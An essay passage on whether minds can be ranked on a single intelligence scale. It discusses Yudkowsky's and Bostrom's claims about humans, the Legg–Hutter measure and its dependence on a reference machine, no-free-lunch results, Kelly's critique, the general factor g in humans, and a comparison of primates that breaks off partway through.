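# Can intelligence be ranked on one scale, and does human evolution show how far above humans it could go?

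## What does it mean to put humans on a scale of intelligence?

Writers on artificial intelligence often picture intelligence as a line. Animals sit low on it, people sit higher, and minds that do not yet exist could sit higher still. "Superintelligence" usually means a mind far up this line, one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. How seriously to take that prospect depends partly on how far the line extends above people and whether it makes sense to rank intelligence on a line at all. Some authors infer from human evolution that people are only just clever enough to build farms and cities, because these came very late in the history of the human lineage.

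The best-known version of the line is in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He starts from the everyday scale, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein and feels complete because nobody deals socially with anything outside it. His own line begins with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left-hand end, and extends far to the right. He places the two people close together because they have the same brain parts and differ at most by "engine tweaks", while both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee.

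The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, telling Yudkowsky that Einstein should be way off on the right. Carl Shulman, cited in the essay, observed that some academics seem to have another scale in mind, on which mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human and college professor are evenly spaced and Einstein comes last, after the "transhuman".

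The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted this picture and added a claim about where humans fall on the line. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argued that they fill that niche because they got there first, not because they are well suited to it. In a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) noted that Bostrom makes this claim alongside the idea that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

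### Five claims in one drawing

Anyone who draws Yudkowsky's line and puts Bostrom's sentence under it makes at least five claims.

1. Any two minds have an order: one stands higher, or they are level.
2. Distances along the line mean something, so that "close together" and "far above" are more than a draughtsman's choice.
3. The human range, which is the span of ability between the weakest and the strongest people, is narrow compared with the rest of the line.
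4. Humans stand just above the civilisation threshold, the lowest level of ability at which a species could build a technological civilisation.
5. There is a lot of room above the strongest humans.

Humans could be near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation without there being much room above them. *How intelligent are we?* (2018), a short post on the blog Technically Exists, argues that humans have roughly that minimum, then adds that it is unlikely to be the maximum that physics allows. The addition is plausible, but it is a separate premise. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Brundage, suggested in 2015 that machines might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may also face. He suggested that such a wall could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. If such a wall limited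 intelligence to slightly above Einstein's level, Bostrom's sentence could still be true.

Other arguments that intelligence could exceed the human level do not depend on the threshold. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that the brain has about 10^11 neurons, each firing at most some hundreds of times a second, and must run on roughly 20 watts and fit inside a skull. Artificial systems need not share those limits. This argument would be just as strong if humans had been intelligent enough to build cities a million years before they did. Its weak point is the inference from more speed and memory to more ability, which Bengio doubted. Carlsmith supports that inference with the variation in ability among people and between species, and with the tasks at which machines had already surpassed humans.

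### What the line is supposed to measure

The five claims have no definite meaning without a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) give a workable one in *Universal Intelligence*, based on what ten definitions by psychologists have in common. Nearly all of the ten describe an individual trying to achieve something in an environment it cannot fully know in advance. Legg and Hutter therefore define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, so the definition covers crows, people and programs. Memory, reasoning and other abilities count only to the extent that they help the agent achieve its goals.

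*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) examines six rival definitions, which equate intelligence with IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning, or prediction.

Legg and Hutter's wording leaves open two questions that complicate any ranking. The first is how long the agent gets to learn. They ask whether a young child, who learns fast but can do very little, is as intelligent as an adult. A test that allows no learning time mostly measures experience, while an agent with unlimited time could succeed by trying every possible solution in turn. They answer that intelligence consists of learning and adapting as quickly as the problem permits. The question matters for human evolution. A person born 100,000 years ago could not do long division, but whether that person was less intelligent than a modern accountant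 depends on whether one counts what people can do or what they could have learned to do.

The verbal definition also leaves the "wide range" open. An agent may do well in some environments and badly in others, and the definition does not specify how to combine these results.

### Orders, partial orders and dominance

A total order is a ranking in which, for any two items, one is higher or they are equal, as with people's heights. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. In both, if A is at least as high as B, and B is at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C. Points on a horizontal line form a total order, because for any two points, one is further right or they coincide. Drawing minds on a line therefore assumes that any two minds can be ranked, which needs an argument.

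Suppose three minds take two tests. A scores 3 and 5, B scores 2 and 4, and C scores 6 and 1. A beats B on both tests, so A dominates B. One mind dominates another when it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. Dominance can't rank C against A or B, because C scores higher than both on the first test and lower than both on the second.

Dominance alone cannot rank A and C, but that does not make them equal. If they were equal, any improvement in A would put A ahead. Raising A's second score from 5 to 6 does not do this, because C still scores higher on the first test, so neither dominates the other.

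Adding up the scores ranks all three, but the ranking can change with the weight given to each test. With equal weights, the totals are 8 for A, 7 for C and 6 for B. If the first test counts double, C comes top with 13, followed by A with 11 and B with 8. A ranks above B under any positive weights, but C's place depends on the weights chosen. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of performance in different areas a fundamental problem, for tests of humans as much as for tests of machines.

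In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly challenges people who believe intelligence can be ranked on one scale to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has a measure that could do this. He adds that a squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

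That conclusion does not follow, because a partial order still ranks some pairs, such as A and B above. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates this with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league center fielder is far better than the post's author at each of these, so we can tell who is the better player without a formula for combining the skills. Carlsmith similarly points out that many things make a house good to live in, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. Kelly's conclusion requires that no machine will ever do better than people at everything. He does say this elsewhere in the essay, but it is a prediction about machines and does not follow from intelligence being only partially ordered.

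Dominance has its own problem, because it depends on which tasks are included in "every task considered". People no longer dominate squirrels if the list includes a task that squirrels do better, such as one involving acorns. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem with the phrases "virtually all" and "of interest", but both require someone to decide which tasks matter.

### A ranking is not a ruler

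Yudkowsky and Hofstadter would both rank the mouse lowest, then the chimpanzee, then the village idiot, then Einstein, but they disagreed about the size of the gaps between them. A commenter on the original post, on the blog Overcoming Bias, identified the difficulty: we can all agree on the order of the points, but what is the scale?

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of what a ranking lacks. A ranking, or ordinal scale, records only which things are greater or less than others. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces his table, which gives the hardness of minerals as an example. On an interval scale, the sizes of the differences also have meaning. In Celsius, for example, the difference between 20 and 25 degrees equals the difference between 30 and 35, although zero degrees is not an absence of heat. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as long"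 makes sense.

One could number Yudkowsky's four points 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 50, 99 and 100, or 1, 2, 3 and 1,000. All three give the same ranking, but the second puts Einstein just to the right of the village idiot, as Yudkowsky drew them, and the third puts him far to the right, as Hofstadter wanted. Unless the scale has a unit, neither man's spacing can be right or wrong.

IQ cannot measure intelligence far above the human range, even though, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes, psychologists often treat it as an interval scale. Legg and Hutter explain that modern scores come from fitting test results to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, commonly a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore gives a person's place relative to other people. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, far beyond anyone in the population, and we could not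 infer from it what its owner could do. Legg and Hutter say that machines need an absolute measure.

Yudkowsky used a unit of sorts, distance "in the space of brain designs". In the discussion under his post, Anna Salamon distinguished two things the scale could measure. The first is the effort needed to design a mind. On this measure, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is far larger than any gap between humans, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. The second is what the mind can accomplish, in solving problems or making technology, and she found the answer less obvious there. Yudkowsky agreed that these are different scales and that the second is less obvious, but he doubted that the two graphs would diverge as much as his critics thought. He also objected to counting accomplishments, because if one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum, he would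 accomplish very little despite having the same mind.

The objection is right that a record of achievements mixes ability with opportunity, but this does not justify measuring intelligence by brain design. One commenter pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so sharing these parts does not show that two species are close in intelligence. Another argued that minor tweaks in design had brought enormous improvements in performance. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the scale should show performance under equal opportunity. The human range may well be narrow on that scale too, but anatomy does not establish this. Finding out requires measuring people and machines on the same tasks.

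### The dates

The claim about the civilisation threshold depends on chronology. The main dates for the last 300,000 years are based on fossils, climate records and excavations. The oldest date, for the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages, comes from genetics, and estimates vary. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, while a 2021 review, *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes*, lists earlier estimates from about 5 million to 10.6 million years ago.

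| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 5.5–6.3 million years ago |
| Brain grows from about 450 to about 1,350 cubic centimetres | mostly in the past 2 million years or so |
| First known *Homo sapiens* (Jebel Irhoud, Morocco) | 300,000 years ago |
| Last interglacial, the warm period before the present one | 130,000–115,000 years ago |
| First farming (south-west Asia) | 11,500 years ago |
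| First cities (Mesopotamia) | 6,000–5,500 years ago |

Yudkowsky's essay gave modern humans "a hundred thousand years or thereabouts". The species is now dated to about three times that age, which lengthens the wait before farming. On the dates in the table, 96 per cent of the history of *Homo sapiens* had passed when the first farmers appeared. The period from the first farm to the present is about 0.2 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Civilisation can look late or prompt depending on which of these two spans is used. The most important date for the threshold claim is when human ancestors first became clever enough, but it is missing from the table, and no fossil or ruin shows it directly.

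## Can all minds be ranked in one order?

A simple model represents each mind as a list of scores, one per ability, and assumes that everyone agrees on which abilities to include and how to score them. We can then calculate how often one mind dominates another.

### Ten abilities

Suppose two minds are scored on ten abilities, and all the scores are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each mind is then equally likely to lead on any given ability. The first leads on all ten with probability 2^−10, and so does the second, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × 2^−10, which is 1 in 512, or about 0.2 per cent.

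In people, abilities are not independent. If scores follow a bell curve and any two abilities correlate at 0.5, the probability of dominance rises to 2/11, about 18 per cent. The ten gaps between the two minds' scores then behave like ten independent draws from a bell curve, with the same eleventh draw subtracted from each, because subtracting a common draw produces exactly this correlation. All ten gaps are positive when the eleventh draw is the smallest of the eleven and negative when it is the largest, and each case has probability 1/11. Dominance would still leave about four pairs of minds in five unranked.

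Those pairs come from one population, but a machine could be ahead of a person on average, with a lead that varies from ability to ability. If the abilities are independent, the machine's chance of dominating depends on its average lead, measured in standard deviations of the lead across abilities, as follows.

| Average lead, in standard deviations | 10 abilities | 100 abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
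| 1 | 18% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 79% | 10% |
| 3 | 99% | 87% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

At three standard deviations, the machine has a 0.135 per cent chance of trailing on any one ability. Its chance of trailing on at least one of ten abilities is therefore at most 1.35 per cent, however the abilities are correlated. But this requires a large lead, about 64 points on every ability if each mind's scores have a standard deviation of 15, as IQ scores do.

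Two minds that are close in intelligence can be impossible to rank even when minds further apart have a clear order. For example, nobody can rank a parrot against an octopus, but it may still be possible to rank a parrot against an oyster.

The more tasks there are on the list, the harder it is for one mind to dominate another, and once one task has broken a dominance relation, adding more cannot restore it. Bostrom's "virtually all" is a weaker requirement, so it is easier to meet when comparing two minds, but it no longer guarantees a consistent ranking of many. Suppose ten minds are ranked from first to tenth on one ability, and for each of nine further abilities the top mind moves to the bottom. Each mind then beats the next on nine of the ten abilities, and the tenth beats the first on nine as well. Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer A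 to B, B to C and C to A. The paradox does not threaten a claim about one machine and one species, but it means that "better at virtually everything" cannot be relied on to order a population of minds.

### Forcing every mind onto one scale

A weighted sum gets rid of incomparable pairs. The hard part is finding weights that express more than somebody's taste. Legg and Hutter made the most ambitious attempt, turning their verbal definition of intelligence into a number between 0 and 1:

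Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent. An environment μ is a rule that sets the probability of each observation and reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in that program halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

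The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a candidate should say 10, although the polynomial 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

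The formula's rankings are sensible in easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have tended to bring reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a small weight. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment in E and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, though no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain serves particular sense organs. Their scale might therefore put a person close to a learning program from 2007, so it isn't clear that it is the scale in Yudkowsky's drawing.

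Nobody can settle the matter by calculation, because no program can compute K. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only asymptotically. Approximations can get closer and closer to the true value, but no finite calculation is sure to reach it, which makes a practical test hard to build.

Others question the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, point out that adding up the results, whatever the weights, assumes that success in one environment can be measured on the same scale as success in another, so that more of one can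 make up for less of the other.

### The reference machine

K also depends on a choice of language, because the same program can be longer in one language than in another. In the theory, this choice is the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program. The values of K on two machines can differ only by a limited number of bits, because each machine can run a translation program that imitates the other. But a difference of just 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

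Suppose agent P has an expected reward of 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 in a card game, while agent Q has the reverse. If the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 5, these two environments contribute 0.116 to P's score and 0.041 to Q's. On a machine where the maze takes 5 bits and the card game takes 3, those contributions are swapped.

Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings can change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without this condition, for any agent that a computer could run, a reference machine can be chosen that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Even an agent that does nothing can score near the maximum, and an AIXI designed around one machine can score close to zero on another.

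The choice of reference machine can make the score favor any agent, even one that does nothing. Consider an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives no reward ever again after any other action. If the reference machine is chosen so that this environment has a very short program, the environment gets most of the weight in the score, and an agent has to do nothing to score high.

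Leike and Hutter say that such a machine should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller tried in 2010 to single out natural machines by how easily other machines imitate them. His attempt failed because the stable distribution it required does not exist. One could instead require a short translation program between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but the choice of the standard machine is just as open.

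Legg-Hutter intelligence therefore gives one total order for each reference machine. These orders might agree about most pairs of minds that anyone cares about, but nobody has shown that they do. Hutter, who helped invent the measure, co-wrote the paper that calls it "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter also proved that, over all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. At the first point where two agents act differently, each action has some environment that rewards it forever and never rewards the other. So in some environment, an agent that does nothing beats AIXI. Dominance can therefore rank minds only on a restricted set of tasks.

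### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems reach a similar result for learning, and the best-known ones concern averages. For example, a program could be asked to predict the fourth digit of each of the sixteen four-digit binary sequences from the first three. Any three digits are followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so every method of prediction is right exactly half the time on average over all sixteen, even one that looks for the pattern and predicts the opposite.

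Other versions don't use averages. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects results showing that every learner fails at some task where another learner succeeds. So if all logically possible problems counted equally, all minds would rank equally, and no mind would be best at every task if the list included all learnable ones.

The no-free-lunch theorems treat all logically possible problems as equally likely, but in the real world some occur more often than others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under the theorem's assumption, it is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that a preference for simple patterns is enough for learning wherever the data have simple patterns. The theorems imply that a mind has to suit its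 world, but they allow some minds to suit this one better than others.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that "general intelligence" is a mistake. They reason that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so specialists do better. They regard humans as specialists who cannot see their own blind spots, and argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards.

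Yann LeCun, a co-author, had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but claimed that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that no real brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

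Even if both sides are right, that doesn't settle whether one mind can far exceed another. The specialist's advantage holds for a fixed budget. A machine with a thousand times the brain's energy might beat a person at every task on a long list, even if, for each task, a specialist with the same energy as the machine would beat it. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to accept this, because they propose that the field aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do.

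Stuart Armstrong, in the 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, set the theorems aside for another reason, which is that nobody needs a mind that performs well in all environments, only in almost all. He worried instead that generality might take a lot of resources. He imagined minds with social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored from 0 to 100, and measured their power by multiplying the three scores. A mind scoring 10 on each has a power of 1,000, while one scoring 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If both take the same resources to build, the lopsided mind gives more power for those resources and is perhaps more dangerous. A commenter replied that people had moved into hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution could produce a specialist for any of them. That is some evidence that a mind able to learn new trades is worth the resources it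 takes, though it comes from a single species.

### Kelly's denial

Besides his list of animals that can't be ranked, Kelly (2017), in an essay also published as *The AI Cargo Cult*, gives another argument that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He compares the scale of intelligence to the old ladder of being, which put fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and people at the top. He says evolution is better pictured as a disk with every living species on its rim, because each has behind it the same three billion years of successful reproduction. He concludes that since there is no ladder of evolution, there is no ladder of intelligence either. But equally long ancestries do not produce equal traits. Blue whales are heavier than shrews, although both have been evolving for the same length of time.

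Kelly also argues that no design can be best in every dimension, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. That may be so, but a machine could lose to every specialist and still beat a person at every task, because people are not specialists at most of what they do either. He adds that two centuries of industry have given us machines that outrun and outlift people, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything physical. That is true, but it doesn't show what was possible, because buyers wanted cranes and cars, and hardly anyone was trying to build one machine that could do both jobs as well as delicate tasks like tying shoelaces.

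Ed Felten, who used the example of centre fielders in his Princeton CITP reply, pointed out that all five of Kelly's "heresies" could be true and superintelligence could still exist. A superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people, which it could do without resembling them or being unlimited. Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

A reader objected under the post that we know which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, and asked whether we understand intelligence as well. We do not, which is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of its components. It matters much less if we compare minds on a stated list, such as the tasks that people now do for a living, because we can check directly who does better.

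### Is every weighting arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case against ranking all minds on one scale. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. To turn that definition into a number, someone would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, give each type a weight, measure performance on each and combine the results. They argue that if one way of doing this, "Model X", gives an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure.

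Using humans as the yardstick does not help, because humans also succeed in only a few settings. In the deep sea or interstellar space, nearly all their plans fail. They cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would rate poorly by standards suited to dolphins.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also note that describing intelligence as growing exponentially assumes a linear order, since a growth curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis. They could have made a stronger claim, because saying that intelligence doubles requires a ratio scale, not just a ranking.

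Philosophers have found the same problem in ordinary words. "Healthy" covers the heart, the joints, freedom from disease and more, and no official formula combines them. In *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2023), D'Ambrosio and Hedden compare such dimensions to voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine voters' rankings of three or more options while meeting a few modest conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reach a milder conclusion for adjectives, which is that there are often several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions, so comparisons are often vague. Combining dimensions is particularly difficult when they have different types of scale, for instance when one gives only a ranking and another has a unit. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), Hedden and Nebel argue that this seems impossible only because of too strict a view of measurement.

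Vague comparisons still have clear cases. It may be vague whether a swimmer with diabetes is healthier than a smoker with a bad back, but both are healthier than a patient in a coma. A case is clear when no reasonable way of combining the dimensions reverses the order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make it plausible that Model Y will give a different number. To show that no mind is more intelligent than another, they would need the much stronger claim that for any two minds, some plausible Model Y reverses their order. They do not appear to believe this. They grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and they define general intelligence in terms of breadth.

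They forecast that machines will stay uneven, with great strengths alongside odd failures, and that people will keep some advantages as long as humans and machines have different architectures. Because this is a prediction about AI systems, it should be tested against their record.

Yudkowsky, whose drawing started the argument, does not defend a strict line either. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, has a page titled *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, which answers no. It argues that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans far outclass chimpanzees, so a similar gap could open between machines and humans. The example shows that a large gap is possible even when intelligence has many dimensions, but not that there is room for another gap above humans. How much of the human lead over chimpanzees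 comes from individual brains is also disputed.

In AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (2025), Daniel Reeves defends the idea of a single scale by comparing intelligence with size. He borrows the comparison from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), an April Fools' parody by Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The parody suggests that largeness might mean height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth times the square of height. With infinitely many such measures, it argues, any machine will surely be larger than a human on some and smaller on others. The parody's conclusion is absurd, so its argument must be flawed, and Kelly's argument has the same form.

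The parody shows that things can be compared even when there are many ways to measure them, but it doesn't show that minds are as easy to compare as bodies. The usual measures of size are few and tend to rise together, so a cargo ship exceeds a person on all of them. Nobody has a short list of the measures of intelligence, and whether they rise together is an empirical question.

Reeves concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in some specific ways. He thinks this stops mattering once people can reshape the world and chimpanzees survive only because people let them. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped him with the argument, still expects even very skilled machines to do some incredibly dumb things, but he also expects them to work around their weaknesses, much as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. If he is right, a mind can fall short of dominance without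 being much worse off.

### What would rule out a mind far above ours

Intelligence cannot be measured on a precise scale, because the weights are arbitrary and the result depends on a reference machine. Nobody can justify saying that a mind has an intelligence of 3.56 or is twice as intelligent as another, and many pairs of similarly intelligent minds cannot be ranked. But if every defensible weighting puts the same mind ahead, these problems alone do not refute the claim that it far exceeds the other.

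One position, which Oldenburg and colleagues call intelligence pluralism, is that each problem exists only for a particular kind of agent in a particular environment. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled, which works in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest. Pluralists deny that ants and people are solving the same navigation problem in different ways. If they are right, it is a mistake to compare minds even one task at a time, and "far more intelligent" is as meaningless as "slightly more intelligent".

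Oldenburg and colleagues point out a serious problem with this view: every species that has survived would count as intelligent, so calling something intelligent would explain nothing. Other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, would become more useful to study. But studying danger also involves comparing systems. If two agents bid for the same house or try to prove the same theorem, one of them can do better, regardless of whether ants count as intelligent.

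The other candidate is a strict trade-off, in which every gain in one ability brings an equally important loss in another. No mind could then be far ahead on all reasonable weightings. Limited energy makes some trade-offs likely among minds with equal resources, but neither the no-free-lunch theorems nor Kelly's engineering maxim establishes such a strict trade-off between minds with unequal resources. If it held everywhere, people who did well on one kind of test would tend to do badly on others, and psychologists have been looking for such patterns for more than a century.

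## Is there one general ability in people and across animal species?

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to score above average on arithmetic, memory and pattern completion. Scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively with each other, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, count it among the most replicated findings in research on individual differences.

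The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a single general ability. If he was right, and if other species have the same ability in different amounts, then a line running from mice to Einstein could show how much of it each animal or person has.

### Extracting g from test scores

The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of what a set of correlated test scores have in common. To find it, a researcher gives many people the same tests, rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, and finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among the people. A test's loading is its correlation with this sum. This method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar, but it first sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test.

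Ten tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, have a total variance of 10. If the tests are uncorrelated, no weighted sum of their scores accounts for more than 1 unit of this, or 10 per cent. If every pair correlates at 1/3, the best weighted sum accounts for 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4 units, or 40 per cent, and each test correlates with that sum at 0.63 (its loading). In real tests, the general factor, g, usually accounts for around 40 per cent of the variance, according to Burkart and colleagues. The rest belongs to narrower groups of abilities, such as verbal comprehension, and to single tests.

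The general factor, g, predicts school achievement, job performance and even health better than any specific ability alone. But it leaves out many differences between people's abilities. If ten abilities follow a bell curve and every pair correlates at 1/3, then one of two randomly chosen people scores higher on all ten only about 9 per cent of the time. In all the other pairs, the person with the lower g scores higher on at least one.

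### Why a general factor does not prove a single cause

Whenever all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, the calculation gives a weighted sum in which every test has a positive weight, whatever made the scores correlate. Spearman attributed the correlations to a single cause, which he thought of as something like mental energy. In his view, each test draws on this energy and on a skill specific to that test, so people with more energy tend to do better on all of them.

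Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent elements, and each test uses a random third of them. Any two tests then share about 111 of the 333 elements each uses, so they correlate at about 1/3. Ten such tests give a general factor that accounts for 40 per cent of the variance, as in the example above. Yet the chance that any of the 1,000 elements is used in all ten tests is less than 2 per cent.

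The correlations are not enough to decide between Thomson's explanation and Spearman's. In Thomson's, two tests that use shares p and q of the elements correlate at √(pq) on average. Spearman's single cause would produce the same correlation if the tests had loadings of √p and √q.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, the mutualism model. In this model, mental processes are independent in early childhood and strengthen each other as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary, for example, learns more from a maths lesson, and the reasoning practised there makes the next book easier to understand. By adulthood the abilities correlate, although they had no common source. Burkart and colleagues point out that the model could also apply to differences between species, because larger brains take longer to mature, which gives these interactions more time.

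Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's account but holds that some processes matter much more than others. Most tests require people to hold information in mind and ignore distractions, and each also requires skills of its own. Someone who loses track of the question will fail it however good their spatial or verbal skills are. The shared processes are therefore bottlenecks, and g arises because many tests share them.

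The strong link between g and working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, fits this theory. Burkart and colleagues give an average correlation of 0.72, and in some studies the two were statistically indistinguishable. But working memory may simply be a good measure of Spearman's general ability. Researchers have also linked g to genes, brain size and the efficiency of processing in the brain, but this evidence is just as ambiguous. A gene, for example, could affect one general cause, many small elements or a bottleneck. Researchers have not found g in one part of the brain. It seems to be a property of the whole system, which rules out a general-intelligence organ but not a general property such as reliable neurons.

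These explanations differ on what it would take to make a mind better at everything. If Spearman was right, increasing one quantity would do it. On Thomson's account, there is no such quantity, and someone would have to improve hundreds of separate elements. Process overlap theory implies that a better working memory would help with many tasks until some other process limited performance. A g score can't show which explanation is right, because it describes how people differ, not what would happen if someone changed one of them.

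### Why g need not rank species

Only differences among the people tested can affect g. If everyone passes a test, or everyone fails it, its scores have no variance and cannot correlate with anything. A test of whether someone can speak in sentences would contribute almost nothing to g, because nearly all adults can, even though it would separate people from every other species.

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares g with physical fitness. He expects that if people took a set of physical tests, including a sprint, a marathon, a swim, sit-ups and basketball throws, all the results would correlate, which would give a physical general factor. That factor would not show that a very fit person can handle any physical task. Human bodies can do far more than evolution prepared them for, such as climbing Everest and skydiving, but they could not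 function on the surface of Venus.

Chollet thinks the human mind is adaptable but specialised. Intelligence tests don't reveal this specialisation because they contain only tasks that humans can do. Other tasks wouldn't help psychologists compare people. His examples of what the tests leave out include multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head and packing shapes in four dimensions. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked them to find the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

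Chollet therefore objects to Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all minds on one absolute scale. He prefers to specify a range of tasks, in practice the human range, and measure how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into new skills within it. This restricts what a ranking can mean, but he sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit. He expects that a system could learn more efficiently than people or cover a wider range of tasks.

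To test whether species can be ranked by intelligence, researchers can give related species the same varied problems and see whether the same ones consistently do best. Physical fitness can be compared in the same way. It makes sense to ask whether horses outrun, outjump and outlast donkeys, but not to rank a salmon and a goat by their times over 100 metres.

### Do the same primates keep winning?

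In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) compared how primates performed in experiments that others had already published. They chose primates partly because most have good eyesight and skilful hands, so the same apparatus suits nearly all of them. Their data cover nine kinds of problem and 24 genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques).

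In one kind of test, an animal had to manoeuvre food off a bent wire, sometimes by first pushing the food away. In another, it watched an experimenter hide food and had to find it after a delay. Two macaques and two chimpanzees saw food hidden in one container of each of eight pairs. The chimpanzees later chose correctly 87 per cent of the time and the macaques 61 per cent.

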